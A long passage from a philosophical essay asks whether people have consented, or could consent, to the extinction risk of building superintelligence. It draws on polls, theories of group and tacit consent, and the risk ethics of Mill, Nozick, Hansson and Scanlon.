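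Nearly everyone would have mixed motives in a vote on superintelligence. A healthy young man might accept the risk for the sake of strangers with cancer, and a dying woman might refuse it for the sake of her grandchildren. Someone might also support a launch because he thinks his neighbours are foolish to fear it and will be grateful afterwards. By Grill's reasoning, this last kind of support should do nothing to justify exposing the neighbours to the risk, however many people share it.

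### How much each person stands to gain or lose

Counting people also ignores how much the decision matters to them. Grill imagines a group of Spartan warriors who train in the mornings and evenings. A proposed decree would ban them from lounging in the courtyard in the afternoons. The 81% who are good Spartans like the spirit of the decree, but it would barely affect them, since they would go for a walk instead. The other 19% can bear the training only because they spend the afternoons complaining to one another in the courtyard, and the decree would ruin their lives.

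In Athens, the decree would build a courtyard. 81% of the warriors there are close to despair because they miss conversation, and the courtyard would matter enormously to them. The other 19% are immigrants from Sparta who dislike the idea but would lose almost nothing. If a group consents when at least 80% of its members do, Athens and Sparta both consent. If support in Athens fell to 79%, only Sparta would. Grill finds this unreasonable, because Athens has a much better claim than Sparta to be treated as a consenting group.

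He therefore thinks any acceptable rule must consider what people would gain and lose. It could give more weight to people with more at stake, or compare the consenters' gains with the non-consenters' losses. Either way, the figures can be gross or net. A gross figure for someone who refuses a policy includes only what she would lose from it, while a net figure subtracts anything she would gain.

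This choice can change the answer about AI. If success would add 20 years to each life and the risk is 30%, the old man with eight years left consents, but the young woman with 60 refuses.

| | His benefit | Her cost | Does the group consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gross** | 14 years (0.7 × 20) | 18 years (0.3 × 60) | No |
| **Net** | 11.6 years (14 − 0.3 × 8) | 4 years (18 − 0.7 × 20) | Yes |

If we use net figures, a benefit that a woman has turned down reduces the weight of her refusal. Grill leans towards net figures because people consider both advantages and disadvantages when they plan their lives, but he leaves the question open. He also recognises that if the rule counts net benefits and costs for everyone, including altruists, it no longer matters who consented. The group "consents" whenever its members gain overall, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Applied to superintelligence,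 this rule would treat Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy as proof that humanity had agreed. With gross figures, other people at least cannot use a woman's own expected gains against her refusal.

### From banning gambling to risking lives

Grill's examples concern rules that take options away from people, whereas launching superintelligence would expose people to death. But he assumes for his purposes that imposing any cost, whatever its size, counts as restricting someone's options, so his rules could formally apply to a launch.

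Grill's reason for accepting group consent fits the launch less well. People sometimes need help to control their own behaviour, as a drinker does when he gives a friend his car keys. The addicts in the gambling town need a ban because they cannot close the casino to themselves alone. Grill also mentions options that each person would like but would give up if everyone else did too, such as dumping rubbish in the city park. A treaty between rival developers might fit this pattern. A launch offers its supporters a benefit while endangering them and everyone else, but it does not help them to control their own behaviour.

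The size of the loss also matters. If the ban on gambling is a mistake, people who miss the casino can campaign to reopen it, move to another town or accept compensation, but the dead can do none of these things. Still, most people accept that public policy may expose a few objectors to a very small risk of death. If a launch carried a one-in-a-billion risk and nearly everyone wanted it for their own sake, insisting on unanimity would seem excessive.

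At a 5% risk of extinction, the comparison with fluoride is hard to take seriously. The expected number of deaths would be 410 million, and if only one person in ten refused, 41 million of those deaths would be among people who had refused. A rule that gave more weight to greater losses would make each refusal count heavily. It would also have to count the sick, who might die without a launch. It is a separate question whether leaving them untreated is the same kind of harm.

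A high enough threshold might still justify a launch, for instance if nearly all adults agreed out of self-interest, the rule counted dissenters' losses without offsetting them against any gains, and careful guardians spoke for the children. But this would be group consent, which permits other people to treat the group as if it had agreed. Mill protects consensual conduct only when the people affected agree, and some of them would have refused. Grill says it may be more sensible to give up on group consent and look for other ways to justify public health policy.

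### Can representatives consent for a population?

Some communities already give or refuse consent collectively. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), a state may not move an indigenous people off its land without that people's free, prior and informed consent. Before approving a project that affects an indigenous people's land, a state must also consult that people through its own representative institutions to seek such consent. If a company wants to build a dam, a people's council can negotiate and decide without getting every household's signature.

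This shows that consent by representatives can be real. But the dam is a much easier case than extinction. The people have an institution they recognise as their own, the company asking for permission is separate from them, and a refusal can keep the water out of their valley whatever people in other valleys decide. If one people refused the risk from superintelligence and the rest of the world accepted it, the refusal would protect nobody unless it stopped the launch everywhere. A family that disagreed with its council about the dam could also move away, though perhaps with great hardship.

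The practice is more helpful on when and how to ask. Wong quotes the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who applies it to geoengineering. Whyte argues that early research that could give outsiders great control over indigenous peoples' basic needs must come with an early consent process that follows those peoples' own laws and ways of deciding. The process should also be a genuine partnership. By that standard, a company that developed a superintelligence in private and then asked the world for consent would be asking too late, because people would have had no say in the alternatives, such as a slower project or a narrower system that only looked for medicines.

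The debate on geoengineering is closer to the AI case because sulphate released into the atmosphere would affect everyone. The Oxford Principles, proposals for governing geoengineering, say that researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent. Wong thinks it practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone affected, and future generations cannot give it at all. But he does not conclude that geoengineering must be undemocratic. People who favour direct participation tend to assume that each person has to agree to each decision, whereas people who favour representative democracy may think it enough that people accept the institution that decides.

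In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research. By 2013, as Wong reports, they had replaced it with political legitimacy, which requires a decision by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This would avoid giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people a veto. But if people have a moral right not to face a serious risk of death without their consent, the institutions would still need that consent to respect their rights.

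It would also be hard to find representatives whom everyone accepted. Wong considers choosing the form of consent to suit the technology and the political beliefs of the people affected. That might work for a project in one region, but across the world, some people would expect a referendum, others would defer to a parliament or elders, and many live under governments they never chose.

Wong distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification owed to each person it puts at risk, and focuses on legitimacy. A world parliament that everyone recognised might well have the authority to decide about superintelligence, much as a hospital's governors have authority over its ventilation system. But the woman with the broken ankle could accept the governors' authority without having consented to the gas.

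## Have people in fact agreed to the risk from AI?

Nobody has held a world vote on superintelligence, so anyone who claims that people have agreed to the risk must find that agreement elsewhere. They could look to opinion polls, or to people's behaviour, since people use AI products and elect governments that let companies develop them.

### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned the best-known poll on the subject. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm first defined "Superhuman AI" for them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also told them that supporters expect enormous benefits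 and critics warn of extreme risks.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop such AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Just 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it, but 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

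The sponsor wanted a result like this, but later polls found similar views. In September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of AI in general, and 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

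The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. The same poll came fairly close to asking whether people would accept a gamble. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from Russian state media, says that 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk for American leadership. The 37% might be willing to gamble, but the question, as reported, did not state the size of the risk.

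Politico's survey also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents in all. Support for a pause was probably 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* describes these figures as the shares of people who see a risk, but its American figure of 47.7% matches the share of Americans who wanted a pause. In Spain, 39.8% wanted development to continue.

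These are all Western countries, where only a small part of humanity lives. Larger surveys have covered more of the world, but they asked about AI in general. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI. An Indonesian who is glad to have a translation app might be horrified by superintelligence or might welcome it, and these surveys don't show which.

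There also seems to be no good survey of how high a probability of extinction people would accept. The 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe might count a risk of one in a hundred as safe, or only one in a billion. A web page called *Should we build ASI* asks visitors to imagine a global vote on artificial superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone dies. That is the right sort of question, but people who choose to visit such a page are unlikely to be representative of humanity. A proper study would ask a random sample of people in many countries about different probabilities.

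### An opinion is not a signature

Answers also depend on the alternatives people are offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that they preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Either result, reported alone, would badly mislead readers about how popular a ban is.

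Small changes in wording also matter. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. These figures are consistent, because a person can worry about something she thinks unlikely.

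Even a perfectly worded poll would not obtain people's consent. Someone who tells a pollster that she would probably sell her house at the right price has not agreed to sell it. The respondents were likewise not giving anyone permission, and 2,000 people could not give it for everyone else. People may also change their minds once they have heard the arguments. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what the public wants from the far future through deliberation as well as surveys, since survey answers on such questions can depend heavily on framing.

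Polls are much better at showing that agreement is missing than that it exists. If 30% of American adults think nobody should ever build superhuman AI, that is around 80 million people. Different wording might halve that number but would not bring it to zero. The 34% who want proof of safety first have not agreed either, just as a patient who says "operate when the test results are back" has not agreed to an operation tonight.

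### Asking for the public's agreement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the statement.

The Statement doesn't define buy-in. If it means the support of most people, it falls short of the consent of everyone in danger, for the same reasons a majority vote does. The two conditions are stronger together, because if scientists agreed that the system was safe, the people who still refused would face far less danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes its director, Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems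 has been asking humanity if this is OK." He says his institute did ask and that humanity found it unacceptable, but the institute asked only 2,000 people, all of them Americans.

Some developers have said that the decision should not be theirs alone. In a 2016 profile in the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of doing this. But the experiments concerned how AI systems should behave, not whether people accepted the risk of building them.

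The heads of the leading companies also acknowledge the danger. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%, though he did not say how much of that was extinction. Two months later, an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him who had elected him and Altman. He answered that no one had, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

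Amodei went further in September 2026 and called for the industry to slow down. The Blaze reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. A slower pace might make the technology safer and leave more time to consult people, but it would not in itself give them a say. Valid consent requires an informed public, and these admissions help to inform it. They also make it harder for the companies to claim they already have consent, since their own leaders say that nobody chose them.

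AI developers may not want what everyone else wants. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking utilitarian ideas in the AI industry, cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one man's estimate and may well be too high, but even a few such people would be poor judges of what risk to accept for a farmer who wants his grandchildren to inherit the farm.

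### Hume's passenger

A defender of the gamble might say that people have agreed tacitly, by their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country, even by travelling freely on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's authority by staying.

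People who object to superintelligence are in one way worse off than Hume's passenger, who can at least escape the captain's authority by jumping overboard, even if it kills him. A woman who deletes every chatbot from her phone and moves to a remote island is in just as much danger of extinction as before. We therefore can't infer from her staying where she is whether she agrees to the risk.

Silence can be consent in some settings. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed. Simmons sets out five conditions for silence to count as consent, and most of them are not met in the case of AI.

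| Simmons's condition | Does it hold for superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| **People know that the situation calls for their consent** | No. Nobody has told them that silence will count as a yes. |
| **They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how** | No. There is no such period and no agreed way to object. |
| **They know when that period ends** | No. Nobody can say which system will be the last that people could stop. |
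| **Objecting is reasonably easy** | Partly. Many people can sign a petition, but developers need not count it. |
| **Objecting does not have terrible consequences for them** | Often, but not under governments that punish dissent. |

Silence, like a yes vote, also gives permission only if an objection could have changed the plan.

### Customers, bystanders and voters

People's use of AI is the strongest apparent evidence of tacit consent, because they choose to use it and benefit from it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, although the public's outlook on AI's future was negative. In the ABC poll, 50% said that AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society.

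These answers are consistent. Someone who buys weedkiller from a chemical company has not agreed to live next to the company's next plant. Likewise, someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter has accepted today's product and perhaps its known faults, but not the risks of later systems. Frequent users are more relaxed about AI, and 39% of daily users in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey supported unrestricted development. But the three approaches that daily users liked best were all forms of regulation. Some people also use AI because their employer expects it, so their use is not good evidence that they like the product.

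People can be resigned to a risk without agreeing to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. The title suggests indifference, but a voter struggling to pay her rent may put the cost of living first without agreeing to the risk from AI. She may also think she can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the 2025 survey, 67% of American adults expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, far more than wanted it.

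Voting is more promising as evidence of consent, since voters know they are helping to choose a government that will make decisions for them. If a candidate promised to permit superintelligence despite a 5% risk of extinction, and a well-informed woman voted for him because of that promise, she would have come close to consenting. But actual elections also involve taxes, immigration and much else, so a voter may support a candidate in spite of his views on AI, or because his opponent's seem worse. And if every candidate would permit the risk, voting for one of them is not consenting to it, just as prisoners who vote on which of two guards should be in charge have not consented to prison.

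Even a clear vote would supply consent only from those who voted that way, whatever authority it gave the winners over everyone else.

### How much risk people accept when they have no choice

If most people have not agreed to the risk from AI, it is involuntary for them. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (*Science*, 1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much difference this makes to the risks people tolerate. He assumed that society had found by trial and error a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so he could infer from accident records what people tolerated.

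Starr measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure to an activity. For voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, he estimated the benefit from what the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he estimated what the activity added to a person's yearly income. At similar levels of benefit, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

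Applied crudely to AI, the first result would mean that people who would choose a 5% risk of death for themselves would tolerate only 0.005%, or one in 20,000, if somebody else imposed it. A defender of the gamble could answer that, by the second result, people would accept a thousand times the risk if AI brought ten times the benefit, which would cancel the difference. But Starr's data came from ordinary accidents, and they don't show that either rule holds for a danger that could kill everyone at once.

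Critics doubted Starr's rules even for ordinary accidents. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and got substantially different results, which suggests that the exact figures depended on his statistical choices. The larger problem is his assumption that people accept whatever risks they live with. By that standard, Hume's passenger would count as accepting the captain's authority because he stays on the ship.

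In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that existing risks were too high. The sample was small and unusual, but the results showed that people can live with a risk for years without finding it acceptable.

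Later work by Slovic and his colleagues also made it less clear that choice itself explains the gap Starr found. People often dread involuntary dangers, cannot control them and think they could kill many at once, and these features may account for much of the aversion to them. The risk of extinction from superintelligence has all these features for somebody with no say over the technology.

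## Does holding AI back also impose a risk without consent?

A defender of the gamble can turn the argument from consent against anyone who wants to hold AI back. A woman with terminal cancer has no say over a delay to superintelligence, just as people who dread it have no say over a launch. If a government holds the technology back for ten years when it would have cured her in two, she dies without having consented to the delay. She can't opt out, because she can't launch a superintelligence for herself alone.

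Bostrom writes that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He adds that other technologies also threaten humanity's survival, and will probably threaten it more in future, and that superintelligence might reduce those dangers. If he is right, both building superintelligence and holding it back are risky.

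The symmetry objection starts from the principle that no policy may leave people facing a serious risk of death unless they agree to it. This rules out launching AI, because some people refuse the risk of extinction, but it also rules out a delay, because some of the dying would refuse to wait. One or the other has to happen. If lack of consent counts equally against both, it can't help us choose, and we may as well pick whichever kills fewer people.

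### How much safety a delay has to buy

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If a launch would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year leads to 62 million deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points saves the same number of lives on average. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk by more than that, for example from 5% to 4%.

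| Length of delay | Deaths during the delay, at most | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| **One month** | 5 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| **One year** | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| **Five years** | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| **Ten years** | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

If the risk is 5% today, a ten-year delay could not pass this test even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe, because it would save 410 million expected lives and lose 620 million. The longest delay that could pass is about six and a half years.

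The calculation assumes that success would prevent every death, including deaths in wars and car crashes. If it prevented half of them, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.38 percentage points. A lag between the launch and the cures makes less difference, since delaying the launch by a year still delays the cures by a year.

It also assumes that all lives count equally, however many years people have left. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill the young as well. If a cure gave each dying person ten more years and extinction took 40 from the average person, the break-even would fall to about 0.19 points. But if success gave everyone Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, the old would lose almost as much by dying as the young, and the break-even would return to about 0.76.

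Some smaller corrections go in different directions. A few of the people who die during a delay would have died in a failed launch anyway, which lowers the break-even to 0.72 points if the risk after the delay is 5%. If a year of waiting carried a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes, such as an engineered disease, the break-even would rise by about 0.1 points. The count also leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom's timing models assume a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, over three times the actual death rate, so they tend to favour shorter waits than this count.

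The most doubtful assumption may be that we should compare averages at all. Hansson describes a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because there are many separate accidents, the government can be fairly sure that a seat-belt law will save about 100 lives a year. Hansson argues that this reasoning fails for rare or unique events, and that no number of other decisions could average out a nuclear war. With superintelligence, the choice is between tens of millions of nearly certain deaths and a small change in the chance that everyone dies. Someone may reasonably give more weight to avoiding extinction than it would get in an average.

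These corrections don't defeat the symmetry objection. Even a break-even of 0.1 points might be too high to reach if safety research were going badly, and real people would die during the wait.

### Killing people and failing to save them

Suppose the hospital with the gas holds 1,000 people, and 60 of them have heart disease that will kill them this week. The gas would cure all 60, but it has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Releasing it would lead to 50 expected deaths (0.05 × 1,000) and withholding it would lead to 60, so releasing it would save more lives in expectation. But if the other 940 people refused, most of us would probably say the doctors must not release it.

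The usual explanation is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Doctors who withhold the gas leave 60 people to die of heart disease, while doctors who release it might kill 940 people whose hearts were healthy. The symmetry objection ignores this difference. Someone who thought killing a person was ten times as bad as letting one die would approve a year's delay that removed only 0.076 points of risk. Someone who thought no number of cures could excuse the danger would not do the calculation at all.

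A defender might reply that everyone in the building will eventually get heart disease. That is more or less true of humanity, but most of the 940 can wait for a safer gas, while the 60 would suffer a severe loss by waiting.

Another of Hansson's examples gives them some support. A chemical factory has a serious gas leak that only one repairman can fix, and he has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. The managers could instead release the gas outdoors, which would expose 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each. That means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still spare the repairman, because sending him to almost certain death would be unfair and infringe his rights.

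The woman with cancer could say that she is in the repairman's position. A delay leaves her facing almost certain death so that everyone else can avoid a much smaller risk. But the managers would be sending the repairman into danger, whereas nobody gave her cancer to protect the public. Her complaint that other people are withholding a rescue is serious, but it is different from his.

### Mill on failing to act

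In *On Liberty*, Mill says that a person may harm others "not only by his actions but by his inaction", and is accountable to them in either case. He thought society may sometimes compel people to help, for example by giving evidence in court, sharing in the common defence or saving a fellow creature's life.

Mill calls holding people answerable for doing harm "the rule" and holding them answerable for not preventing it, by comparison, "the exception". He thinks compelling people to act requires much more caution, but that many cases are clear and serious enough to justify it.

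Mill's exception lets society enforce a duty to act when acting is "obviously a man's duty". It might well apply to a company that withheld a safe cure for cancer. But it is hard to see how anyone could have an obvious duty to save some people by endangering everyone else. A company that decided not to build a dangerous superintelligence would therefore have a good defence under Mill's rule, even if people died whom the superintelligence might have saved.

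### Is a ban mere inaction?

A government that bans superintelligence stops other people from helping the dying, which goes beyond failing to help them itself. If a policeman blocks the road to a hospital for no reason and a patient dies in the ambulance, he can't excuse himself by blaming the disease. Mill describes freedom as pursuing our own good in our own way, as long as we do not deprive others of theirs or "impede their efforts to obtain it". A woman with cancer could fairly say that a ban impedes her efforts.

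This is probably the best point in favour of symmetry, because it shows that a ban needs its own justification. But suppose the only fast route to the hospital runs through a crowded market, and the policeman stops the ambulance because it would probably hit someone. He has still interfered with the patient's rescue, and she may still die. He did so to protect people who never agreed to the danger, which is the reason Mill accepts for interference. The patient's strong claim to the ambulance does not entitle her to have it driven through the crowd.

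The justification for holding AI back is weaker when the danger is smaller. If the ambulance had only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anyone, the policeman should let it pass. The justification also covers only dangerous AI, so it would not support a ban that stopped a harmless program from searching for cancer drugs.

The distinction between doing and allowing therefore doesn't divide the options neatly. A company that chooses to hold back is declining to help, while a government that bans the technology is interfering, though it does so to stop someone else from imposing a risk. Neither causes the cancer, but the government may be responsible for deaths that a better policy would have avoided.

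### If the rule is right, why may anyone drive?

The policeman who lets the ambulance pass allows its driver to impose a tiny risk on people who have not agreed to it. Drivers impose such risks whenever they leave home, and pilots do so whenever they fly over a village. If lack of consent were enough to forbid a risk, society would have to forbid driving and flying, and anyone could veto whatever others do that puts them at risk. A defender of the gamble may say that superintelligence just imposes a larger risk of the same kind.

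Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights has to be before taking that chance no longer violates them. One could set a limit on expected harm, but people who believe in natural rights have no obvious place to put it, because they think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Nozick admits that he has no satisfactory answer.

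Nozick considers three policies for a risky act. Society could prohibit it, allow it if the agent compensates whoever it actually harms, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone at risk. Driving comes fairly close to the second, because insurers pay the victims of accidents. Nozick thinks this policy is unsuitable for acts that people dread even when they expect full compensation. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think her lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid.

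Extinction makes the second policy useless, since there would be nobody left to pay or receive the money. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggests that a person could, while alive, sell the right to his posthumous compensation to a company that buys many such rights. No company would pay anything for a right it could collect on only after human extinction.

The third policy is possible, because a developer could pay everyone before the launch. The cost would be enormous, given the $170 trillion for Americans alone. Money would not be enough anyway. Nozick allows crossing people's boundaries without their prior consent only when getting that consent is impossible or very costly, and he explicitly excludes cases where the only obstacle is that the victim refuses. Asking all 8.2 billion people may be too costly, but a developer already knows that some of them object.

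Nozick also asks whether society should compensate people it stops from taking risks. He thinks it should if the act is an important part of ordinary life, as when a person with epilepsy is forbidden to drive and has to pay for taxis. He thinks it owes nothing to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on someone else, or to a manufacturer it forbids to use an unusually dangerous process. An AI developer looks more like the manufacturer. The dying are different because they have not tried to endanger anyone, but Nozick's principle gives them no claim either, since he compares people with the normal situation, in which there is no superintelligence to cure them. It would still be decent for people who gained safety from a delay to spend some of their money on medical research.

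### Risks that people impose on each other

Ordinary driving also differs from a launch in that a driver endangers other drivers about as much as they endanger her. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, calls such risks reciprocal and argues that people must bear them without compensation as part of living together. He argues that someone who, without excuse, creates a much greater risk than others impose on him should pay for the injuries it causes. Two aeroplanes flying near each other create reciprocal risks of a collision, but a plane flying over a house does not, because the people in the house pose no danger to the pilot.

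One of George Fletcher's examples is the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring coal mine. The courts made the reservoir's owner pay, although he was allowed to build it and had not been negligent himself. George Fletcher thinks the courts would have decided differently in textile country, where neighbours had mills, dams and reservoirs of their own.

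By this standard, superintelligence resembles the reservoir in mining country. A farmer in Peru creates far less risk for an AI laboratory than it creates for him. Two rival laboratories might create reciprocal risks, as two reservoir owners might, but a farmer living below both reservoirs would still face a much greater risk than he created.

But Fletcher's theory is about who should pay after an accident, not which risks to forbid. The owner could lawfully keep his reservoir as long as he paid when it burst. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the theory even for compensation and argues that reciprocity is overridden by how far each party could have avoided the risk and by who gets the benefits. The first consideration counts heavily against AI developers, since they can decide not to build and the farmer can do nothing. Whether the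 second also counts against them depends on whether the cures reach Peru.

Reciprocity explains why people put up with the risks of traffic, but launching a superintelligence could not become acceptable just because more people were doing it. If every country built a dangerous one, the risks would be reciprocal and much worse.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to bear risks that other people create, and asks what could override it. Showing that the total benefits exceed the total risks is not enough, because one person could bear the danger while another got the benefit. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict. It would forbid a stranger from driving across Stockholm, since the trip slightly raises Hansson's chance of being run over and doesn't benefit him.

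Hansson's solution is to judge the whole system of risk-taking. Other people may endanger a driver by driving because he may drive too, and he is better off if everyone may drive than if nobody may. People need not exchange the same kind of risk. A woman might live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people near a distant factory bear a risk from the production of something she uses every day. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, because a society could expose its workers to great dangers for the benefit of a protected upper class and still leave them slightly better off than they would be outside it. His final rule is that nobody should bear a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

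This rule could permit some risk of extinction, perhaps a large one. If a successful launch were certain to give the young woman with 60 years left another 20, launching would raise her life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 25%. That threshold falls quickly if the treatments might not reach her.

| Chance that the treatments reach her | Highest risk at which she gains life expectancy |
|---|---|
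| **100%** | 25% |
| **50%** | 14% |
| **10%** | 3% |
| **0%** | None |

Hansson's rule has to hold for each person, so if someone had a 10% chance of treatment, everyone's risk could be no higher than 3%, however much other people stood to gain. It would be unfair to expose someone to any risk for benefits that would never reach them. Before launch, a developer relying on the rule would therefore need a credible plan for distributing the cures, and could not just hope that they would become cheap later.

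Even then, a launch fits poorly into a system of exchanged risks. The system works in traffic because people keep benefiting from one another's journeys over many years, and a city can change a dangerous junction after an accident. If a launch killed everyone, there would be no later benefits to balance the loss and nobody left to learn from it. Control over ordinary driving is also shared more equally than control over launching a superintelligence, which only a few people could do. Hansson's rule includes advantage and fairness but leaves open whether an equitable system must give people a say in the risks they bear, though such a system probably should for a risk this large.

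### Each person's prospects

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers another way to protect individuals from decisions based on totals. Roughly, it holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It compares people's complaints one at a time, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one. Risk makes this comparison difficult because the result can depend on whether it is made before or after the outcome is known. A vaccine may protect every child from a mild illness but kill one in a million. Beforehand, every child may have good reason to take it. Afterwards, the parents of the child who died have a stronger complaint than anyone who would have been mildly ill without the vaccine.

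In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick favours judging by each person's prospects beforehand. This approach, ex ante contractualism, can allow vaccination and driving without everyone's agreement. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James explains that judging by outcomes instead makes most public policies hard to justify, since almost any of them will kill someone. He also warns that a view based only on prospects may be hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

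How much a year's delay in AI must reduce the risk of extinction for a person to break even depends on that person's prospects. If successful AI would immediately prevent all deaths, the required reduction is roughly the person's own chance of dying during that year.

| | Chance of dying this year | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy 20-year-old** | 0.07% | 0.07 percentage points |
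| **Average person** | 0.76% | 0.76 percentage points |
| **Man with severe heart disease** | 50% | 50 percentage points |

Suppose a launch now would carry a 5% risk of extinction, and a year of work would eliminate that risk. The delay would raise the sick man's chance of dying this year from 5% to 50%, while a launch would raise the 20-year-old's from 0.07% to 5%. His complaint against the delay is about nine times as large as hers against the launch, and contractualists cannot add up the complaints of all the healthy people to outweigh it. Contractualism could therefore favour the launch, even though it seems designed to protect individuals.

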